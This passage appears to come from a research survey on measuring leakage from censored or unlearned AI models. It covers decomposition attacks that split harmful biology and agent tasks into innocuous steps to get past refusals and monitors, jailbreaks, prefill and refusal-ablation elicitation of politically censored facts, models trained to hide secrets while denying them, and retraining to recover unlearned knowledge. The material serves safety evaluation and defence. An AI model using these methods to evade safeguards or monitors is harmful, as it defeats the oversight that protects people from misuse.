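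A tester can also estimate how many queries an attack needs. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a minimum of log₂(1/δ)/I queries, where I is the number of bits each query reveals about the attacker's target and δ is the error rate the attacker will accept. At 0.01 bits per query and an error rate of 1%, an attacker needs at least 664 queries. In the paper's experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full written reasoning needed a few dozen.

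Their figures suggest that a provider can slow an attacker down considerably by hiding the reasoning and the scores. But the attacks in these experiments were meant to reveal a model's hidden instructions, get past its refusals, or bring back what it had unlearned. The query counts therefore do not show how quickly a user could infer a restricted fact from permitted answers.

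## Which test questions reveal real help?

A test question can show that a censored model's permitted answers helped someone only if that person could not have answered the question without them. In work first published in June 2025 and since revised, Brown and colleagues find existing test sets flawed because weak open models can already solve the tasks or censored models do not refuse them.

HarmBench, for example, is too easy. Brown and colleagues used a simple ready-made jailbreak to test a range of models on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks. Most of the models, including weak ones, scored above 80%. These scores may overstate what the weak models know, because StrongREJECT, which graded the answers, can miss false ones. Even so, when weak models score that high, the test leaves little room to measure how much more a stronger model helps.

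WMDP has the other fault, which is that Claude models rarely refused its questions, so a user who wants the answers can just ask. Splitting the questions up even lowered accuracy compared with asking them directly. Brown and colleagues also tried to build a test from hard mathematics questions and standard jailbreak requests, but they found no question in either source that was both difficult and refused. They therefore developed a procedure for generating new questions, which they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD).

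### Misuse uplift

Brown and colleagues calculate misuse uplift as follows:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the attacker completes correctly with the censored model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak model completes alone. The attacker can run the weak model herself, and it does not refuse.

Suppose a test has 40 questions about the Varley archive. A user's own small model answers 12 correctly by itself and 26 after consulting the Varley model. The uplift is (26 − 12)/40, or 35 percentage points. The 12 answers the small model already had don't add to the uplift, even if the Varley model repeats them.

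Uplift is cruder than IIL because it isn't affected by changes in confidence that leave the chosen answer the same. But it penalizes misleading answers more strictly, since a false reply that turns a right answer into a wrong one lowers uplift by as much as a leak would raise it.

Some researchers use "uplift" for a broader estimate. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could estimate how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, then enter that estimate into an "uplift model" of how far the safeguards discourage misuse. This calculation concerns the risk from a deployed system, whereas Brown and colleagues compare two test scores.

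### Three conditions for a question

Brown and colleagues require questions that weak models can't answer, strong censored models refuse, and a helpful-only model can answer. Otherwise, a low score may look like good censorship when the weak model could already answer the questions or the censored model lacked the information. If the Varley model names the second factory's town as soon as somebody asks, the uplift is high, but the test doesn't measure jailbreaking or inference.

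To find questions that met all three conditions, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions as more dangerous ones on the same topics, which produced 4,800 candidates. They tested these on three strong models that seldom refuse (DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) and kept the 4,042 on which all three agreed. Of those, they kept the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused. They then tried the questions on two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, and kept those that the pair got wrong in at least four of five runs. That left 50 biology questions. The paper's appendix gives different figures, with 7,500 candidates over three rounds and 57 survivors, seven of which the researchers dropped because they resembled others.

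The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weaker models had been guessing among four options, they would have been wrong in at least four of five runs on about 63% of the questions, and the filter would have kept roughly 780. So they must have known most of the answers or worked them out from the wording of the options. For those questions, an attacker could get most of what Claude withheld by asking a free model.

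The researchers also checked whether the remaining questions test knowledge of biology. They ranked ten models by a combined score on biology questions from three established tests, including WMDP, then compared this ranking with the models' rankings on the new questions and on WMDP's biology questions. The correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.94 for the new questions and 0.11 for WMDP's.

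Even with only ten models, a correlation of 0.94 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figure for WMDP may be low partly because good models now get similar scores on it. When several models score between 83% and 86%, one or two questions can change their order.

The same procedure produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The uplift on these was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

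### How much the censored models added

Brown and colleagues write that separate questions raise performance by "nearly 50%". That is about the gap between GPT-5's score when asked directly (1.3%) and the trained asking model's score with GPT-5's help (50.6%). But they define uplift relative to what the attacker could do without GPT-5.

The best figure for that starting point comes from a control experiment in which the untrained asking model, Qwen2.5-7B, split up each question, answered the parts itself and combined the results. It got between 27.6% and 33.2% right, depending on the number of parts. Guessing gives 25%, so the model gained little from reconsidering the question by itself. Glukhov and colleagues had not controlled for this effect.

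The table takes 30% as the baseline and turns the earlier scores for five of the seven censored models into uplift, in percentage points.

| Censored model | Asked directly | Best of the four jailbreaks | Separate questions | Separate questions, trained asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −28.7 | −11.3 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −27.0 | 16.7 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −15.0 | 37.3 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
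| o3 | 1.3 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 52.0 |

The negative figures arise because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A real attacker who meets a refusal can fall back on her own model, so she never does worse than the baseline. The jailbreaks lack this fallback, but the attack with separate questions has it, because the asking model always gives a final answer, even if GPT-5 refuses to help.

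This makes a big difference for GPT-5. If all the failed jailbreaks had ended in refusals, and the asking model had then got 30% of those questions right by itself, the best jailbreak would have reached about 43% instead of 18.7%. That is close to the 45.3% for separate questions. The 43% is an upper estimate, because some of the failures were probably wrong answers that an attacker would not recognise. Even so, the scoring explains part of the large gap between the two methods on GPT-5. GPT-5's permitted answers still gave real help, an uplift of 15 to 21 points.

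On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreak gave more uplift than separate questions, even when the trained asker posed them. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker the strong model's answer to the whole question, so the attacker does not need a small model to piece one together from partial replies.

The researchers chose questions that Claude refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers most of them when asked directly, so those questions fail the refusal condition for Gemini. A tester comparing attacks on a particular model has to check that the model refuses the questions.

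### Attackers with stronger models

GPT-5 helps less when the attacker starts with a better model. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four larger open models, each of which asked GPT-5 six separate questions. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the test questions correctly alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without it. Help from Gemini 2.5 still raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 20 points and Qwen3-235B's by 12.

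With help from GPT-5, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 34% to 71%. Much of that gain probably doesn't reflect new knowledge, because Llama refused some of the questions when asked directly. Attackers can remove such refusals from an open model with modest further training, so the 34% baseline is too low.

Whether a question meets the difficulty condition depends on which weak models the tester chooses. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-72B, which could answer two thirds of the supposedly difficult questions. Two of the three models that supplied the reference answers, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, are also open. The uplift of 15 to 21 points therefore applies to an attacker who can run only a small model.

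Brown and colleagues reply that open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by at least six months. They add that a provider can still help an attacker who has an equally good model, because it may run its own model a hundred times faster than she could, or connect it to tools and private data that she can't reach. They also suggest a small model as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expert knowledge, though only trials with people can show how imperfect it is.

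### Weak points in the question set

Fifty questions are too few to distinguish close scores. If we treat them as a sample of all questions of this kind, the standard error of GPT-5's 45.3% is √(0.453 × 0.547/50), or about 7 percentage points. The paper gives a margin of 2.5 points, which presumably reflects repeated runs on the same 50 questions. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak (67.3%) beat the trained asker (65.6%) by 1.7 points, which is less than one question.

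The answer key is also uncertain. Brown and colleagues took agreement among three models as a sign that an answer was correct, as earlier work had. But models trained on much the same text can share mistakes, and the difficulty filter would tend to keep questions with those mistakes in the set. When the key is wrong, a weak model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question looks hard.

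The last filter could therefore turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose the three models had agreed on a wrong answer to 1% of the 1,227 refused questions, or about 12. If all 12 passed the filter, they would make up almost a quarter of the final 50 questions. On those questions, a successful attack would mean only that the asking model had picked up the stronger models' error.

The answer key may contain errors, since Qwen3-235B matched it on only 73% of the questions even though a Qwen3 model had helped to set it. Refusals, random variation or a difference between versions could also explain the mismatch. The correlation with biology ability is reassuring, but strong models may share errors as well as knowledge. A biologist could settle this by checking the key to the 50 questions. The researchers share the questions only with people who apply for access, because of the risk of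 misuse.

Another problem is that Qwen2.5-7B helped select the questions and then served as the baseline. A question has a 63% chance of passing the filter if the model guesses at random, but a 98% chance if the model holds a false belief and answers correctly only 5% of the time. The set will therefore contain more questions that Qwen has misconceptions about than a fresh set of equally hard questions would, which lowers the baseline and makes the uplift look larger.

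In the control experiment, Qwen scored slightly above chance, so the effect was probably modest. The difficulty filter also did not use the four larger askers. Testers can avoid the problem by using one weak model to select questions and another of similar ability to measure the baseline.

### Tasks for agents

Tests for agents have had the same two faults. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, from June 2026, reports results for three agents on two older benchmarks. On 99 OpenAgentSafety tasks in which the user has a malicious aim, the agents refused 11.1% to 29.3% and completed 30.3% to 65.7%. On MT-AgentRisk, they refused 20.3% to 54.5% and completed about 30%. When agents accept so many harmful tasks without any splitting, a tester learns little about whether splitting them gets past a safeguard.

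The researchers built a benchmark, DecompBench, to test this. It has 253 tasks in eight categories, such as data theft and financial crime, and the agents carry them out in an isolated copy of a workplace's software. Each task has to meet four criteria:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It takes several steps that depend on one another.
- Each step looks harmless by itself.
- The whole task is too difficult for a weak model that does not refuse.

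The researchers tested the last two criteria directly. They showed 1,522 separate steps to three guard models, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. A human annotator agreed with the guard models on at least 94% of a sample of 150. The researchers also gave all 253 whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that does not refuse requests, and it completed none.

A run counts as a success only if it passes every check for the task. About three quarters of the checks apply fixed rules to the state of the software after the run, and a language model judges all or part of the rest. Checking the software's state largely avoids the problem of judges accepting plausible but false answers, because the agent must have produced the actual result.

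The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent refused and the percentage that it fully completed. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its steps.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
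| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused nearly all the tasks when given them whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of them when they were split into steps. Failures on the split tasks were usually due to mistakes, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of any agent's failures.

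GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the newest models from their companies in the test, refused more often than the older ones and completed fewer tasks. The researchers read the records of the models' work and attributed the failures to overthinking, so the whole drop shouldn't be credited to better safeguards. Each of these models also had only one run.

DecompBench is less informative about uplift because the weak model attempted only the whole tasks, not the separate steps that GPT-4o had prepared. Its 0% is therefore not a fair baseline for the 68% that stronger agents reached on split tasks. The open models in the table give a better comparison. GPT-5-mini completed 36 percentage points more of the split tasks than Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model that anyone can download. But GLM-5.3, a larger open model, did better than both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An attacker who could run GLM-5.3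 would, on average, have gained nothing by switching to either.

### One message or a whole account

A monitor that reads an account's messages together may detect a pattern that a filter for single messages misses. To measure this difference, Brown and colleagues labelled messages derived from their own refused questions as harmful and messages derived from WMDP as harmless. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

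The guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on separate questions. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. The test is hard because even the harmless messages deal with hazardous subjects. Jailbreaks were still easier to detect, probably because the message contains traces of the forbidden request.

The researchers then built a detector that keeps up to 30 of an account's most suspicious messages and gives them to a model together. With Llama 3 70B as the model, the score for separate questions rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86 for accounts. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method seems to need a model that can reason about the messages as a group.

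Even the better detector would be hard to use for automatic blocking. When the researchers set it to catch 90% of the harmful users, only 13% to 19% of its alarms were correct. A provider that blocked every flagged account would block at least four innocent users for each harmful one. In real traffic, where harmful users are probably much rarer than in the test, the ratio would be worse.

Companies already combine the two kinds of monitoring. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that block unsafe-looking replies and start an automated review, with human reviewers when necessary. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may also block a user's identifier for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It asks businesses that build on its models to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

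A provider can also look for patterns across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with BSD, tests a monitor that groups similar conversations from different users and has a language model read the suspicious groups. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the cyberattacks that agents had spread over several accounts, while one that read each conversation alone caught 55%. Both wrongly stopped 1.47% of the harmless conversations.

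The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic became very heavy. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider needs further evidence or controls, such as a reliable way to link one person's accounts, to stop a persistent attacker without refusing many honest users.

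## How much do politically censored models still reveal?

The tests described so far have mostly involved hazardous subjects, on which researchers cannot publish their results in full, or restrictions that the researchers added themselves. Tests of political censorship avoid both problems. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain facts about Chinese politics and history, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These facts are public elsewhere, so a tester can check a model's answers and publish them with the questions. Many of these models also have public weights, so a tester can run them without the provider's filters and train them further.

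In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) chose these models partly because nobody built their political censorship for an experiment. Researchers who study concealment usually train a model to hide something, and this training can leave traces that make the secret unusually easy to find. The censored models also occasionally answer some sensitive questions correctly, so a tester knows they have knowledge to recover.

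### Questions and reference facts

The researchers started with 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan, Xi Jinping and COVID-19. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each, 960 in all. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average ratings, subject to a limit on the number per topic. They used 10 of these to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the test.

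Since a refusal scored 50 and a false answer 0, this method favoured questions that Qwen answers falsely over questions that it always refuses. Casademunt and colleagues did this deliberately, because they preferred questions that get a mix of true and false answers. They expected that removing a model's tendency to refuse would easily deal with the questions it always refuses. The test is therefore weak evidence about subjects on which a model never gives a true answer.

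The researchers marked the answers against a list of facts for each question. To build the lists, they had GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 broke the answers into single claims, a program merged near-duplicates, and Gemini 3 Flash rated how likely each claim was to be true. A claim also had to appear in at least three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why the police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a document calling for democratic freedoms.

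The list depends on language models at every step, so a mistake that GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini share would count against a censored model that got the point right. Some of the "facts" are interpretations. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after police used force in a Hong Kong metro station in 2019. An answer could reasonably contradict that without hiding anything.

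### One answer or ten

Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1. Gemini 3 Flash then checked each answer against the list of facts and marked each one as mentioned, missing or contradicted.

Casademunt and colleagues scored the results in two ways. The single-answer score, which they call the chat setting, estimates what a user gets by asking once. It consists of the average share of facts that an answer mentions and the share of answers that contradict at least one fact. The pooled score, which they call the interrogation setting, combines all ten answers and counts a fact as recovered if more answers mention it than contradict it. If six answers correctly put the Varley factory in Ostby and four put it in Carrow, the town counts as recovered. If the numbers are reversed, it counts as a falsehood.

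Pooling answers recovers more facts because no single answer covers them all. Even for GPT-4.1 mini, an average answer mentioned only 82.0% of the facts, while ten answers together mentioned 97.8%. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 44.9% to 68.8%.

Repeated attempts raise an ASR similarly, but the pooled score also accounts for wrong answers. A model that guessed at random among the region's four towns would name Ostby in more than half of its ten answers only about 2% of the time.

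The pooled score still depends on the list of facts, which a real user would not have. A fact counts as recovered even if only one answer mentions it, as long as none contradicts it. To someone reading the ten answers, a fact mentioned once would look the same as a detail invented once. Inventions that contradict nothing on the list also don't affect the score. The score is best read as how much a model reveals to someone who can recognise the truth, and most users would learn less.

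### Getting the facts out

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, gave 26% of the facts in the pooled mode and contradicted 44%. It gave 73% and contradicted 20% after being fine-tuned on conversations in which a user asks the assistant whether its previous reply was honest and the assistant answers truthfully. These conversations were unrelated to the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model itself.

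The researchers also tried several other kinds of technique:

- instructing the model to be honest;
- starting its reply for it;
- having it continue a plain text instead of taking part in a chat;
- putting examples of truthful answers before the question;
- removing the internal pattern associated with refusal from its weights;
- pushing its internal activity towards a pattern associated with truthfulness.

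Most of the techniques recovered more than simply asking did, but the gains varied a lot between models. An instruction to be honest raised the smaller Qwen's score by less than half a percentage point. For Qwen3-32B, the examples worked best, raising the share of recovered facts from 68.8% to 85.9%. The fine-tuning that had worked so well on the smaller model reached only 77.3%.

Some of these techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship and may have little to do with honesty. Examples of ordinary conversation, unrelated to truthfulness, also made Qwen3-32B's answers more honest. So did fine-tuning on general chat data, though not when DeepSeek had written the replies. This fits the view, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper".

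Casademunt and colleagues then tested three much larger Chinese models with the two best techniques that do not require changing the weights. The table gives the pooled results for all five models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of facts recovered and the second is the percentage contradicted.

| Model | Asked normally | Continuing a plain text | Examples before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
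| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 / 43.8 | 60.9 / 22.1 | 49.7 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 / 22.2 | 85.1 / 7.5 | 85.9 / 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 / 24.8 | 86.7 / 2.0 | 92.0 / 3.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 / 30.8 | 91.7 / 2.2 | 87.4 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 / 32.2 | 80.5 / 7.2 | 67.2 / 20.1 |

Both techniques worked on all three larger models. With them, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 revealed more than either of the small models, while Qwen3.5-397B revealed less than Qwen3-32B. When examples came before the question, DeepSeek-R1 scored within six percentage points of GPT-4.1 mini, which had supplied the facts. No technique removed all the falsehoods from any model, and even at its best, the smaller Qwen model contradicted a fifth of the facts.

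### Telling true answers from false ones

A user who gets ten conflicting answers might ask the model which to believe. To test whether this would work, Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them and asked it whether they were accurate.

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its true ones. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, flagged 89.8% of the same false answers and 6.1% of the same true ones. The smaller Qwen flagged 95.5% of its false answers but also 29.0% of its true ones. The censorship thus affected what the models said about these topics much more than their ability to judge statements they were given.

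The results depended heavily on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether the answer it had just given was inaccurate in any way, it reported errors in 51.6% of its true answers and only 20.5% of its false ones. They also excluded answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, so a user would face harder cases than the models did. Even so, a user without an answer key is better off than she would be with a model that simply guessed.

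### What a refusal count misses

Counting only refusals would have missed most of the censorship in the three larger models. When asked normally, they refused 16% to 20% of the time, but 38% to 44% of their answers contradicted at least one reference fact, and their answers mentioned only 15% to 25% of the facts on average.

Fewer refusals can come with more falsehoods. When the researchers removed the pattern associated with refusal from the smaller Qwen, its refusal rate dropped from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. The model also mentioned more facts per answer (24.5%, up from 14.1%), so the change helped, but far less than the drop in refusals would suggest.

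A model can also withhold an answer by deflecting. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors, drawn from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They excluded any prompt that any of three non-Chinese models classed as unsafe, so that ordinary safety rules would not explain the result. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these prompts. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%.

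These are shares of the censored replies, because the researchers had discarded every prompt that R1 answered properly. To compare subjects, they wrote another 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. When the researchers translated the original prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found much less censorship in the same model. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which the authorities had suppressed articles. It returned an error or nothing for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the model's written reasoning contained words from the topic, but its final answer contained none. Neither happened with any of 20 topics unrelated to China.

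The gap between the two audits comes partly from how they define censorship. Naseh and colleagues would count a stock statement that Taiwan has always belonged to China as censorship, but it would pass Qiu and colleagues' keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan". The two teams also used different prompts, and R1 wrote out its reasoning for nearly all of the 646 topics but skipped it on the censored English prompts. So neither percentage is a general censorship rate for R1. In both audits, though, open refusals were a small part of what the researchers found.

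The second audit also shows that a tester should read more than the final answer, because R1's visible reasoning sometimes contained material that its answer left out. To estimate how much, Qiu and colleagues had another DeepSeek model, V3, write an answer from R1's reasoning, then compared it with R1's own answer. Among the 286 topics about particular events, the word "transparency" appeared only in V3's version 52 times. Some of these differences may reflect style rather than censorship, since the two models would have worded their answers somewhat differently anyway.

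Omissions are the hardest to count, because every answer leaves something out. GPT-4.1 mini's average answer omitted 18% of the facts on a list drawn from its own answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) used other models as the standard. It analysed 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, in up to six languages. It counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as that a person had committed a certain type of crime.

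Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused to discuss Chinese politicians but often left out points that most other models included. Counting only refusals would have made it look like one of the more open Chinese models.

The evidence for this is thin, however. In the analysis of crimes, the models agreed on at least one point for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so a single omission changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Wenxiaoyan also gives shorter answers than most, and the panel that sets the standard is mainly Western. GPT-4o, an American model, also left out a crime that most models mentioned for 9% of the 310 relevant figures from developed countries outside the United States.

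Models from several countries also refused more often on questions linked to their provider's home market. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about figures from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues did not investigate whether the companies intended these patterns, and some refusals may have occurred only because a model did not recognise the name.

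### Finding out which topics a model refuses

All of these audits began with a list of sensitive subjects, so they could not find restrictions that nobody had thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that gets the list from the model itself. A program writes the start of the model's reply so that the model continues by naming sensitive subjects. For each new subject, the model then writes six requests and tries to answer them. If it refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the program records the subject as refused and uses it to search for more.

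To check how complete such a list is, the researchers used Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, whose developers have published the training data for 36 topics it should refuse. Within 1,000 prompts, the program found 31 of these topics, although the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking Tulu for a list found 28 with fewer prompts, so the program had only a small advantage on this model.

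It was much larger on a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Asking that model directly for its forbidden topics did not bring up the politically sensitive ones, while the program found about a dozen groups of them, including protests, human rights and censorship itself. But Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of the replies when they put their 10,030 prompts to what appears to be the same model. In the program's test, the model wrote the requests itself, and some may have been more provocative than questions from social media. Finding that a model refuses a topic in one test does not show how often it will refuse ordinary users.

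Rager and colleagues also examined a version of this model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the political censorship. The full version refused none of the political topics. A compressed version, which stores each weight with less precision to reduce running costs, refused ten groups of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025. Perplexity's own test had correctly found the full version free of censorship but had not covered the compressed version.

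The method has two main limits. It finds only refusals, so it would miss a topic on which a model gives false answers instead of refusing. It also requires a service that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. According to the researchers, OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer this at the time.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Political censorship is a realistic test, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the developers trained the models to hide. In an experiment from October 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave up the realism in exchange for a known secret. They trained three kinds of model to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it:

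- One gives hints about a secret word but never says the word.
- One obeys an instruction hidden in a simple code but does not reveal what the instruction is.
- One gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it.

The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they checked that the third model chose the right option in questions whose answer depends on the user's gender. They then tried to extract each secret and gave the results to a smaller language model, which tried to guess the secret. This smaller model is similar to the asking model in the experiments on IIL, but here the score was the share of correct guesses rather than a change in belief.

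In all three cases, the most effective method was to have the secret-keeping model complete a text the researchers had begun, either its own reply or the user's next message. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped the guesser every time, but less. A developer who wants to know what a model conceals may therefore learn more from giving it a well-chosen opening to complete than from full access to its internals, at least for secrets as small as a word or one of two genders.

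One of the methods that worked best on models with artificial secrets failed on real censorship. When Casademunt and colleagues had the Qwen models write the user's next message, the share of facts recovered fell from 68.8% to 53.6% for the larger model and from 26.5% to 18.4% for the smaller one. The larger model usually wrote another censored answer, and the smaller one tended to stop after a few words. Techniques that work on artificial secrets therefore also need to be tested on models censored for practical reasons.

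### Political facts and weapons knowledge

The high recovery rates in the table may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that political censorship may be easy to get around. They also raise the possibility that even leading models cannot withstand these techniques. They tested no safeguard against weapons knowledge, so their experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

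The results may differ for models that withhold knowledge about weapons. Developers who worry about weapons often put filters around a model as well as training it to refuse, but the researchers tested the Qwen models without filters. The most effective technique on the smaller Qwen also required changing its weights, which users of a closed commercial model cannot do freely. If a developer has kept the dangerous material out of the training text, none of these techniques can recover it.

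The knowledge also differs. Most of the reference facts are names, dates and events that a model can state in a sentence each. Helping somebody with a dangerous procedure usually takes several correct steps in the right order, and Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks harm reasoning more than recall. A model could therefore reveal 90% of a list of separate facts and still describe a procedure badly.

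## Can deleted knowledge be inferred again?

Most of the politically censored models still held many of the facts they left out or contradicted. Unlearning is supposed to delete the knowledge itself. But a developer who says a model has forgotten a fact could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Who could exploit a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer states the fact | Ask for it, in plain and in disguised wording | Anyone who can send the model a message |
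| The fact is no longer in the weights | Retrain the model on other deleted facts, then ask for this one | Mainly someone who can retrain the model |
| Nobody can derive the fact from what remains | Check whether the model still knows other facts that imply it | Anyone who can ask about those other facts |

Developers mostly test whether the model still states the fact, and plain questions don't test even that well. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model about invented authors and then made it unlearn two of them. Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. Yet disguised questions drew out deleted information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for a version that had unlearned nothing. These percentages are rough because the judge that scored the replies also counted partial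 leaks, and a manual check agreed with it on only seven replies out of ten.

### Is the fact still in the weights?

For *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates deleting a fact from hiding it. Their definition of deletion is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that the true year had been 1949, and that a developer had trained a model on texts giving that year and then made it unlearn the date. If the unlearning works, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years had been in the training text. In symbols,

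I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the trained weights and U is the unlearning method. I is the mutual information, which is zero when the weights reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another. They make the model unlearn all of these facts, divide them into five equal parts, retrain the model on four parts, and test it on the fifth. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold the facts, retraining should undo this, and the model should recall the fifth part too. If unlearning removed the facts, retraining cannot restore the fifth part, because the other four contain no information about it.

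The main experiments used the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The questions each had four options, with 628 used for retraining and 157 for each test. They covered the years of twentieth-century events, general academic subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The experiments used three unlearning methods. One, from Li and colleagues, disturbs the activity in some of the model's layers when it reads text on the subject to be forgotten. Another trains the model directly against the facts, and the third trains it on wrong answers.

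Deeb and Roger report the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns marks. A model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scored 70%. With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of what the original model knew beyond guessing. The researchers also used the held-out questions to pick the best of several retraining runs. This favours the attack slightly,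 although much of the effect should cancel out if they chose the original model's score in the same way.

Two checks support the method. In the first, researchers retrained a model on invented birthdays it had never seen, and it got at most 31.2% of the other birthdays right, not far above chance. Retraining on some facts therefore taught it little about the rest. In the second, they put birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, locked those layers, and ran the unlearning on the second half. This lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 35%, but the birthdays had to still be in the locked layers. Retraining raised accuracy to 83%, so the test found most of the hidden knowledge but not all of it.

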